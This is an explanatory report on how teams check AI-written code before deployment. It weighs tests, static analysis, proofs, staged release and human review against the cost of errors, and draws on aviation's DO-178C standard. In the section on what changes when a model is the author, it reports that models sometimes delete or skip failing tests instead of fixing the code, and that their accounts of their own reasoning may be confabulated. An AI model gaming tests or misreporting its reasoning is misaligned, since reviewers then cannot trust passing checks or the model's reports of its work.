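# Checking AI-written code before deployment: when people must review it, and how the stakes set the amount

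## What it means to check AI-written code before use

AI-written code is code that a language model wrote, whether a person or another program requested it. Checking it before use means collecting evidence that it does what its users need, and deciding whether that evidence is good enough to let the code run where mistakes have consequences. Software teams have checked human-written code this way for decades. But models write code far faster than anyone can read it carefully, so teams now have to choose how much to check each piece of code, who should check it, and how.

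A team keeps its program in a shared codebase. Anyone who wants to alter it proposes a change, which is a set of edits, usually by opening a pull request. This is a page where others can see the edits as a diff (old lines beside new ones), comment on them and approve them. Merging the change makes it part of the codebase, and deploying it puts it into production, meaning the machines that real users depend on. Human review means a person other than the author reads the change and decides whether to merge it.

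### From request to production

Suppose an online shop's payment provider sometimes fails to answer, and a developer tells a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run commands by itself), "If the provider doesn't answer, try again, up to three times." It is unclear whether "three" includes the first attempt, or what counts as not answering. Every later check compares the code with some reading of that request, so all of them can miss the ambiguity.

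The agent edits fourteen lines and adds a test. Testing means running code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with expected ones. This test replaces the payment provider with a stand-in that doesn't respond to the first two attempts and then accepts the payment. The code retries twice, the order goes through and the test passes. This shows how the code behaves for one sequence of responses on one machine, but not for sequences that nobody tried. If the code treated a declined card like a missing response and submitted it four times, no test would fail, because none covers declined cards. An agent that misread the request is also likely to write a test that fits the misreading, so a passing test from the code's own author is weaker evidence than one from somebody else.

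Static analysis examines the program's text without running it. It finds faults such as misspelt variable names, a number where the program needs a date, or a library with a known security hole. The guide to reviewing AI-generated code from GitHub, a widely used host for shared code, puts tests and static analysis first, before questions about purpose or design. In the shop's case, an analyser might well flag the catch-all error handling that treats a declined card the same as no reply. It would have no rule about customers paying twice, because that concerns the shop's business rather than the programming language.

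Proof, or formal verification, covers more cases than testing. Someone writes a specification in a mathematical language, and a program checks an argument that the code meets it for every allowed input. For the retry code, one could prove that the loop stops after the third retry whatever the provider does. Most everyday changes never get a proof because the specification can take longer to write than the code. A proof also covers only the requirements in its specification, so if nobody wrote down that a customer must pay once, the proof doesn't show whether the code ensures it.

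A person reading the change can check it against requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, a reviewer who has worked with payments will ask what happens if the provider took the money but its reply got lost, because retrying the payment would then charge the customer again. The usual remedy is to send the same reference number with each attempt so that the provider can recognise a repeat. But reviewers tire and skim, so failing to find a problem is poor evidence that the code has none.

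There is one fairly well documented example of how these checks fit together at a company where models write most of the code. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of a post that Anthropic published on 15 October 2026, describes the process for Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic builds on its Claude models. Claude runs the tests, and a separate agent reads the diff without having seen the work that led to it. Automated tests then run on every platform. More agents look for bugs and security flaws, and any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier rates the risk of the change, and if the rating is low, no person has to approve it. Finally, a merge queue repeats the checks against the newest version of the codebase, because two changes that pass separately can break the program together.

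Even then, the change goes first to Anthropic's own staff, then to users on an early channel, and finally to everyone else. Staged release shows how the code behaves under real traffic, which no earlier step can do. It also limits the damage, since the team can switch a new feature off without deploying anything, but it does not undo harm that has already happened. If the shop tries its retry code on one customer in a hundred, it may notice the double charges within a day and turn the code off, but it still owes those customers refunds. A fault that affects one order in a million may not appear in the trial at all.

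### Tested, correct, safe to deploy

The retry code shows that passing tests, being correct and being safe to deploy are different properties, though people often treat them as the same. Code passes its tests when it gives the expected results on the tests' inputs. It is correct when it does what its specification requires for every allowed input. It is safe to deploy when the expected harm from running it, in a given place and with given safeguards, is acceptable.

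The version that resubmits declined cards passes its tests but is incorrect. Once that fault is fixed, the code does exactly what the developer requested, but it can still charge people twice. It could also make an outage worse, because if thousands of checkouts retry at the same moment, the extra traffic may take down a provider that was only slow. Conversely, the shop can safely deploy incorrect code if its only error is a wrongly rounded column in a report that three employees read each month, and someone can fix it later. Safety therefore depends on how much harm an error would do as well as how likely one is, and nobody can judge that harm from the code alone.

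### Two meanings of "kernel"

In writing about AI-generated code, "kernel" has two unrelated meanings. The kernel of an operating system, such as Linux, is the core program that shares out memory and processor time, controls devices, and runs for as long as the machine is on.

A GPU kernel is a small program for a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. To add two lists of a million numbers, an ordinary program might go down the lists pair by pair. A GPU kernel describes what to do with one pair, and the chip runs many copies of it at the same time, each on its own pair. Training and running an AI model consist largely of such work, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. A faster kernel therefore saves a lot of money, which makes writing kernels an attractive job to give to a model.

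These kernels are also hard to check. Copies that run at the same time can interfere with one another, and the fault may appear in only one run out of many. Rounding also makes results depend on the order of operations. With ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes out as 1. A fast kernel usually adds numbers in a different order from the reference implementation, the slower trusted version that testers compare it with, so small differences are normal. Testers have to set a tolerance, the largest difference they will accept, and what counts as correct depends partly on that number.

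### How much code models write

In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers". According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Pichai did not explain whether Google counts lines or whole changes, or how it treats a line that a model suggested and an engineer rewrote.

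Six months later, Sundar Pichai called the number "like meaningless" because AI now influences every piece of code at Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He prefers other measures, such as submitted changes and rollbacks, in which engineers reverse a change they had already submitted. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that submitted changes rose by 30% and rollbacks fell by a third in the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model. However, faults that take longer than that to appear would not have led to a rollback yet.

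Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives Claude's share of the company's merged code as more than 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative, partly because its attribution has gaps and partly because other automatic tools, not people, produced some of the remaining lines. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's filing for its stock-market listing credits Claude with more than 90% of "contributions" to the codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing never defines a contribution and takes the figure from internal records that no third party has verified. The higher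 figure may reflect growth in Claude's share, a different way of counting, or both.

The measured share of code written by AI can vary widely depending on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It concluded that the figure held for a minority of teams, and that the average for merged lines across the company was more like 50%.

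Google and Anthropic both report on themselves and sell the models in question. They are probably not typical either. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* draws on developers at more than 500 organisations, who estimated their own shares in the first quarter of 2026. That survey is also limited, since it records what developers believe and DX is a vendor, but rounding can't explain the gap between about 30% and 75% or 90%.

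### What changes when the author is a model

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as reconstructing a colleague's intent and weighing it against what the project needs. Over the years, the reviewer also learns, for example, that one colleague is careful with databases but careless with time zones, and divides her attention accordingly. She can also ask the author about any line that puzzles her.

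A reviewer has much less evidence for judging a model's code than a human colleague's. It is hard to learn where the model is reliable, because it may get a difficult algorithm right and a simple date wrong in the same file. The reviewer can ask it why it wrote a line, but the answer is more generated text. Heander and colleagues caution that even a transcript of the model's reasoning may be confabulation, a plausible story with no firm connection to how the model produced the code.

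Reviewers also learn less from how AI-written code looks. A struggling human author tends to leave traces, such as clumsy names or a comment admitting doubt. Generated code reads smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so a reviewer can't use its polish to decide where to slow down. GitHub's guide warns of code that "looks right" but misses the intent. It also lists faults that are rare in human work, including deleting or skipping a failing test instead of fixing the code, calling functions that don't exist, and referring to software packages that nobody has published. An attacker can register an invented package name and publish malicious code under it. If the model has deleted or skipped tests, a passing test run is very little evidence that the code works, so the reviewer has to read the edits to the tests as closely as the edits to the program.

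The number of changes also makes checking harder. Changes entering Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September, @IT reports. Reading 30,000 changes at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, a full day's work for more than 300 people. The strain extends beyond AI companies. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study of more than 700 software companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard. The time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49% after coding agents arrived, and TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the averages as 7.03 days before and 10.48 days after.

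AI-written code also makes it less clear who the author is. Independence requires that whoever checks a piece of work did not produce it, which is easy to apply when one person writes and another reads. Heander and colleagues observe that the person reviewing a model's code is often its co-author, because they wrote the request and steered the revisions. The shop's developer, who overlooked the lost reply when she wrote her request, will probably overlook it again when she reads the result. Teams have to decide whether asking for code counts as writing it. The Claude Code team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, and that person may be the one who submitted the change.

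Review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody there keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Perhaps nobody ever did on large projects, but each part used to have someone who had written it. When AI-written code fails, the engineer on call may be reading it for the first time.

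### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Heander and colleagues asked 17 practitioners to list the difficulties of reviewing generated code and vote on which groups of problems were dangerous. Problems with trust received 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes. The group was small, and the researchers ran the study with JetBrains, which sells programming tools, so the result is only a guide to what experienced developers worry about.

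Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that software researchers rarely define trust, and that some measure it by how often developers accept a model's suggestions. In psychology, trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on someone or something for a thing that matters, whether or not one can monitor them. It differs from reliance, which means acting on the output.

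Suppose the shop's developer distrusts the model but merges its retry code unread because the release goes out at five o'clock. She relies on the model without trusting it. A colleague who has seen the same model do good work for months may trust it, but still read every line because the code handles payments, and then reject the change. Anyone who measured trust by counting accepted changes would wrongly conclude that she trusts the model and he doesn't.

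Her merge is also a case of overreliance, because she accepted an output that was wrong. If the code had been sound, she would have done the same thing without causing a problem, so nobody can identify overreliance from behaviour alone, without knowing whether the output was right. The opposite error is to reject good code, or rewrite it by hand, because a model produced it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for the task. Drawing on philosophy, Baltes and colleagues distinguish trust that is accurate by luck from trust that has good grounds. If a developer trusts a model with payment code because everyone at the last conference did, that trust may be accurate, but the developer has no good grounds for it. A record of what earlier reviews of the model's payment code found would provide some.

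## Rating the cost of an error and deciding how much checking it justifies

A team that knows how reliable a model is still has to judge the stakes, meaning how much harm a mistake would do. The stakes depend on how severe the error is, how far it spreads, whether anyone can undo it and how soon somebody would notice.

### What makes an error expensive

Severity is the harm an error does to each person or system it affects. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 302,600 AI-written commits (saved sets of edits) on GitHub, describes an error by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Copilot edited a test script for Intel's depth cameras to use a named constant that it never defined. The script crashed, and a maintainer fixed it more than three weeks later. A broken test script wastes some of an engineer's time, but the same mistake in an infusion pump's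 software could injure a patient.

Reach is the number of people or systems an error affects. In Firecrawl, a popular open-source project, the coding agent Devin made an error that left a function using an undefined variable, so any program that called the function would fail. Reach has little to do with the size of a change, since ten new lines in a library that thousands of programs share can do more damage than a thousand lines in one team's private tool.

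The team can fix some errors, such as a button that turned the wrong colour, just by restoring the old code. A script that reorganises stored data is more dangerous. If it deletes the column that holds customers' addresses, restoring the old script doesn't bring the addresses back. The team needs a backup, and still loses whatever customers entered after the backup was made.

The time before anyone notices a fault varies widely, even for faults that look alike. In ArchiveBox, a web-archiving tool, Claude Code wrote a routine that ignored every error while loading a file, so a damaged file would have produced no warning. Somebody fixed that within hours. The Firecrawl fault lasted 42 days, even though it caused a crash. In another project, Devin added a web request with no time limit in December 2024, so the program can hang forever if the other server never responds. The fault was still in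 the latest version when Liu and colleagues checked.

For an error that does steady damage, a team can estimate the loss by multiplying the cost per case by the number of cases a day and the number of days until someone stops it, then adding the cost of anything the team can't undo. Suppose the shop's double charges affect 200 orders a day and each costs $25 in refunds and support. The shop loses $5,000 if it notices after one day and $200,000 if it notices after 40 days.

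### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth doing when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the change contains a serious defect, d is the share of such defects that the check finds, L is the loss if one gets out, and c is what the check costs. The left side is the loss that the check can expect to prevent. The cost should include the reviewer's time, the delay to the release and the hours that people spend on false alarms.

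Suppose some made-up but plausible numbers: 5% of changes have a serious defect, a reviewer finds half of those defects, and a review costs $100. On an internal dashboard where a defect would cost $2,000, the review saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $50 on average, which is less than it costs. On a payment path where a defect would cost $2 million, the same review saves $50,000 on average. The review breaks even when a defect would cost $4,000.

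Adding a second reviewer, who also finds half of all serious defects, costs another $100. The first reviewer has already cut the chance of a remaining defect to 2.5%. If the two reviewers miss defects independently, the second halves that chance, which is worth $25,000 on the payment path.

But two reviewers with the same training tend to find the same defects. Suppose there are 100 defective changes and each reviewer finds 50, but 45 of those are the same. The second reviewer then adds only five, a tenth of the 50 the first missed. The gain on the payment path drops to $5,000, or to nothing if both reviewers find exactly the same 50.

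| Loss if a defect gets out | First review saves | Second review saves, unrelated misses | Second review saves, mostly shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $50 | $25 | $5 |
| $20,000 | $500 | $250 | $50 |
| $200,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $500 |
| $2,000,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |

When an error would cost $20,000, the second $100 review is worth paying for if the reviewers miss errors independently, but not if they mostly miss the same ones.

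Different programmers often make the same mistakes, and so do different models. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

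The best recent evidence on models comes from Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026). *Last Secure Code Benchmark* tested six coding agents on 450 tasks built around real security holes. No agent produced working, secure code for 56% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, only about 34% of the tasks would have been left unsolved, even if every agent had solved just 16.4%, the lowest rate among the six. The agents therefore tended to fail on the same tasks, but the overlap was partial. The best agent secured 113 tasks, and the six together secured 198.

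Wu and colleagues suggest that having a second model review the first model's work would catch more errors than either model alone. They may be right, but they tested models on writing code, not reviewing it. It is safer to choose a second check that fails in different ways from the first. After a general code review, a test that replays known attacks or a review by someone who knows payments will probably add more than another general review.

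### How often AI-written code is defective

The worked example assumed that p is 5%, but published estimates range from about 1% to more than 70%, largely because researchers count different things at different stages. In the rule, p is the chance that a serious defect remains when the check begins, so it depends on what earlier checks have removed. For example, in *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of one codebase written entirely by Claude, the model introduced an error on 15 of the 105 occasions when it wrote code. Four of those errors were in the program itself (3.8% of the 105 occasions), and the rest were in its tests. The process caught all 15 before any commit, so a reviewer would never have seen them.

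The highest estimates come from security tests. Wu and colleagues told their agents what the software should do without mentioning security, which is a common way to ask for code. The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Even the strongest agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack in only 25.1% of tasks.

One agent, Kimi-K3, rebuilt a service that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks, and its code passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests. But the code read the uploaded files with a setting that lets a file determine which Java objects the program creates, and it failed all four security tests.

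The researchers built each task at a spot where a real program had already had a security hole, and they favoured large fixes in large codebases. So the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. It suggests that where a security mistake is easy to make, current agents usually make it unless someone warns them. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the six and helped write the tasks, although it ranked near the middle.

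When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's share of secure, working solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Adding that sentence takes almost no effort, so it is a better first step than most reviews.

The kind of defect matters too. Across the six agents, 34.3% of attempts succeeded on memory-safety tasks, where the defence is a local check that careful programmers include anyway. Only 0.7% succeeded on tasks where the program had to withhold information not labelled private in the request. A reviewer who knows the business is likely to be most useful on tasks of this second kind.

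Other laboratory studies had similar findings. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave 500 prompts to each of seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, and found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the outputs on average. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a research review, describes the BaxBench benchmark, in which attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that new code can be drastically less secure when the surrounding code is insecure, because an agent may copy existing patterns. A team with an old, insecure codebase should therefore assume a higher p than these figures suggest.

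Surveys of code in real projects find far fewer problems. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files attributed to AI, of which 12.1% had a detectable weakness. The share was highest among Python files. Liu and colleagues ran automatic analysers before and after each commit and found that 9.1% of commits added at least one issue, but most of these issues were untidy code, such as unused variables. Only 1.7% of commits added a security issue, and 0.5% added an error likely to make the program fail. These figures could be too high or too low, because about one in seven of the issues that the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm, and an analyser can't find a fault for which it has no rule.

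Reviewers may also object to code that passes its tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to judge 296 AI-written changes without saying who wrote them. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed their automated tests. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes in the sample, all of which had been merged into the projects years earlier.

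Some rejected changes broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were only badly written. Half is therefore too high an estimate of the share with serious defects. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike a human developer, had no chance to revise their work after comments.

Projects mostly don't revert AI-written code more often than human code, which suggests that it isn't much worse in practice. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed pull requests from five agents and from people for 90 days after merging. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The other three agents' rates were not statistically different from people's.

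*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found much lower revert rates than Kraishan did, but a similar spread. Projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits, but they reverted commits by the agent OpenHands more often than human ones. Part of the gap between the two studies may arise because Kraishan counted any revert-style commit that touched the change's most heavily edited file, and some of those commits may have undone something else.

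Other comparisons are mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found slightly fewer bug-causing commits in agents' pull requests than in people's. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI needed more modification later.

More modifications don't necessarily mean more defects. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study inside one company, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which a defect wouldn't cause, so they seem to have been busier in general.

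None of these studies assigned work at random. People may well give agents the smaller and clearer tasks, which would make the agents' results look better. Revert rates also reflect only the faults that somebody noticed. Nobody has a reason to revert a program that works well but has an undiscovered security hole, so low revert rates are compatible with the poor security results.

Vendor surveys report more alarming numbers. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders told Undo, which sells debugging tools, that their organisation had had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. This figure is a poor guide to the risk of any single change. If each organisation had merged 10,000 AI-written changes in that time, about 81% would have had at least one incident even if only one change in 6,000 caused one.

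New Relic, which sells monitoring software, claims that AI-written code causes nearly twice as many critical problems in production as human code that colleagues have reviewed. But Help Net Security's article on the study, *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, reports that most of the teams often release AI-written code without checking it line by line. The difference may come as much from the missing review as from AI having written the code.

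For a routine change that has passed its tests, a p of a few percent, perhaps 5%, seems a fair starting point. For code that handles logins, uploads or private data, written from a request that didn't mention security, a p in the tens of percent would be more prudent. Raising p from 5% to 50% lowers the break-even loss for a $100 review from $4,000 to $400. Such code usually has a high L too, so the case for reviewing it is strong even if both estimates are well off.

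### When staged release can replace review

Staged release reduces the loss from a defect (L) without changing its probability (p). Suppose a defect would cost $200,000 if it reached every user, and review would save $5,000 on average. If the team first releases the change to 1% of users, notices the defect there and switches the change off, the loss is about $2,000. Review would then save only $50 on average, and the team can reasonably skip it.

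Staged release works for faults that show up quickly and that the team can fully reverse. If a new page layout loads slowly or a search box returns errors, ordinary monitoring will detect the problem within hours, and going back to the old version restores what users had before. Staged release can even work better than review for faults that appear only under heavy traffic or after an unusual sequence of events, because these are hard to see in a diff.

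The saving shrinks fast if the trial misses some faults. Suppose it reveals nine in ten serious defects and the tenth reaches everyone. The average loss is then 0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $200,000 = $21,800, which raises the value of a $100 review to $545. So before dropping a review, the team needs to list what could go wrong with the change and ask which faults the trial would reveal.

A trial often won't catch silent data corruption. If new code writes the wrong tax rate into some orders, nothing crashes and no customer complains. The wrong figures go into invoices and the annual accounts, and the trial has been over for months by the time an accountant spots them.

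Leaked data is worse, because nobody can retrieve it. A trial may not trigger the fault, since ordinary users don't attack the software. In a Microsoft project called Data Formulator, Copilot wrote a database query that included a table name exactly as the user supplied it, which could have let an attacker add their own commands. Every normal table name worked, so a trial with thousands of well-behaved users would not have revealed the flaw. According to Liu and colleagues, the code stayed in the project for several weeks.

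When faulty code can injure people, a trial on a small group limits how many are hurt but does not make each injury less severe. Sending a faulty update to 1% of insulin pumps is better than sending it to all of them, but no hospital would accept that as a way to find out whether the update is safe.

### What a run without failures can prove

Even when failures are visible, a trial must be long enough to mean something. Let f be the chance that the code fails on any one use. If uses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

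(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 uses without a failure, a team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower.

Say the shop takes 100,000 orders a day and tries its retry code on 1% of them. After three days without a failure, it has 3,000 orders and an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. At that rate, releasing the code to everyone would mean 100 failed orders a day. To get the bound down to one in a million, the shop would have to run the trial for 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a failure.

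And that assumes the trial orders resemble later ones, someone would notice a failure, and the code stays the same. If an agent rewrites the code on the third day, the count, strictly speaking, restarts at zero.

Butler and Finelli of NASA used this kind of calculation to argue that testing alone cannot establish the failure rates required of life-critical software. Typical requirements are a failure probability of one in ten million to one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. One in a billion over ten hours means one failure in about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running ten copies side by side would wait about 114,000 years on average to see the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years. By the rule of three, they would need about 30 billion hours of testing without a failure to have 95% confidence that the software met the requirement.

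They also considered ways around this problem, such as feeding the system inputs faster than in real life. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. But a flight-control computer takes about ten inputs a second, and a test can rarely run much faster than that.

Another way to estimate a program's failure rate is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. On that trend, testers would need to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

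The third is to write several versions and let them vote, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that the versions' failures would not be independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might mistake this for proof of independence.

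Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is a little more hopeful, and shows that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli's argument seems sound for systems that run continuously. It applies to both human-written and AI-written code, because writing a flight controller faster does not shorten the test. The argument shows that engineers need other grounds for calling such software safe, such as proofs and a disciplined design process, but not that the software is unsafe.

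### What if p and L are guesses?

The main objection to the expected-loss rule is that nobody knows the values of p, d and L, and multiplying three guesses can make a bad decision look precise. Estimates of p span almost two orders of magnitude, d varies with the reviewer and the type of defect, and L is often a guess by the person filling in the form.

The usual reply is that a team only needs to sort its changes into a few tiers, which requires knowing L to within a factor of about ten. The review of the payment path saved 500 times its cost, so it would still be worth doing if the estimates were a hundred times too high. Errors in the estimates matter most near break-even, where a wrong decision costs little. On the dashboard, a p of 10% instead of 5% would be enough to reach break-even, but a wrong decision there costs only about $50 on average.

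With the numbers used here, changes that could lose a few thousand dollars need only automated checks and a staged release. Changes that could lose tens or hundreds of thousands need a human reviewer, unless any fault would be visible and easy to undo. If the possible loss is larger or the harm is irreversible, the team adds further checks and makes sure they don't all miss the same faults.

This reply is convincing for most commercial software, but it fails when someone puts a change in the wrong tier. An error in a dashboard that three people read may seem harmless, but if one of them starts using the dashboard to set prices, the loss may be a thousand times larger, even though the code hasn't changed. Teams should therefore rate how the output is used as well as the code, and rate it again when that use changes.

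Multiplying the probability of an error by the loss, L, also doesn't work for life-critical systems, where L includes deaths and the required failure rate is too low to measure. When the probability is tiny and unknown and the loss is enormous, the result could be almost anything. For these systems, it makes more sense to set the amount of checking by the worst plausible consequence alone, which is roughly how safety standards assign their levels.

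## What safety standards and law require at each level of risk

Commercial aviation is the clearest case of basing the amount of checking on the worst plausible consequence. Its main document on software is DO-178C, completed in 2011 by the industry bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with the regulations. A company may use another way if the agency agrees that it is equally safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 20-115D* (2017) closely matches the European text.

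### How aviation grades software

Engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed, and the worst outcome determines the software's level, from A to E. Each level has a list of objectives, which are statements the company must show to be true (for example, that the source code complies with its detailed requirements). The company must meet some objectives "with independence" from the author.

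| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew struggling to fly | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Much heavier crew workload, perhaps minor injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
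| D | Slightly heavier workload, or inconvenience | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Published counts give the same number of objectives but differ on how many need independence. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5, three more than the table at every level. On either count, level B has 13 more than level C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA analysis of DO-178C's reasoning, also lists 13 that level B adds. The disagreement is therefore probably about three objectives that apply at every level, and it doesn't affect how much the requirements increase from one level to the next.

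Holloway and Graydon's lists also show who has to read the code. At level D, the company tests the finished program against its requirements, and nobody needs to read the source. At level C, somebody must compare the source with the detailed requirements, but this can be the programmer who wrote it. From level B upwards, someone else must do the comparison. Unlike the expected-loss rule, this scheme has no term for the cost of a review, so a company can't skip one because it is expensive.

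The required test coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, also rises with the level. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make each decision, such as an "if", come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, may open only if there is weight on the wheels and the throttle is at idle, or if a mechanic has set a maintenance switch. A model writes "or" where the requirement has "and", so weight on the wheels is enough to open them at any throttle setting. Two tests satisfy level B: one in which all three conditions are false and the reversers stay shut, and one in which there is weight on the wheels, the throttle is at idle and the reversers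 open. The faulty code passes both. At level A, the testers must show that weight on the wheels alone changes the result, so they have to test that condition with the throttle forward and the switch off. That test fails because the reversers open when they should stay shut.

MC/DC is practical because it doesn't require testing every combination of conditions. A decision with 20 independent conditions has more than a million combinations, but as few as 21 tests can be enough. But MC/DC measures only the code that exists. If the model had left out the throttle, testers could reach full coverage without ever moving it. DO-178C therefore requires tests based on the requirements, and traces, which are records linking each requirement to its code and tests. At levels A to C, the traces also run from the code back to the requirements, which exposes any code the model added that no requirement calls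 for.

Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C uses evidence of correctness alone to support a conclusion about safety. They consider this reasonable in aviation, because a separate safety process supplies the requirements and assigns the levels. If that process overlooks a hazard, developers can comply perfectly and still produce a correct implementation of a bad requirement. Holloway and Graydon warn that adopting DO-178C alone would not serve software developers well if they write their own requirements. Many teams that use coding agents do write their own.

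### When a company may leave generated code unchecked

Aircraft makers used programs to write code long before language models, typically by turning control diagrams into source code. AdaCore, which sells such tools, says in *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* that a tool needs qualification when it automates, reduces or eliminates a process and nobody verifies its output. Qualification means collecting evidence about the tool itself under a companion document, DO-330. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that the standards committee wanted to encourage automation, as long as the tools were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced.

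The evidence a tool needs depends on the harm its mistakes could do. A code generator can put a fault into the aircraft, so unless someone fully verifies its output, it needs tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1), the strictest, for level A software, and TQL-2, TQL-3 and TQL-4 for levels B, C and D. A checking tool can only miss a fault, so it usually needs just TQL-5, even for level A software. It needs TQL-4 at levels A and B if the company also uses its result to justify dropping another check.

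A language model that writes flight software is a code generator in this sense. To use its output unchecked at level A, a company would have to qualify the model to TQL-1, under objectives that closely resemble those for flight software. Pothon describes requirements that cover every function of the tool, including how it responds to abnormal inputs, so that it doesn't produce wrong output. Engineers can write such requirements for a program that translates diagrams into code, because they can specify what code each symbol should produce. Nobody knows how to write them for a model that accepts any English sentence and may produce different code when given the same sentence again.

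Even if someone managed to qualify a language model, the qualification wouldn't last. AdaCore notes that qualification applies only to a particular project and a particular use of the tool. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that checks code by mathematical analysis, warns that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification. Vendors replace their language models every few months. Under EASA's guidance, a company that modifies approved software should also analyse the effects of a new tool version.

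The practical alternative to qualifying the model is to check everything it writes. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a tool must be qualified when a company plans to rely on its output without full manual verification. If the company does verify all the output, the model needs no more qualification than a text editor. But the company then saves only the time its programmers would have spent writing the code, because it still has to do all the reviews and tests.

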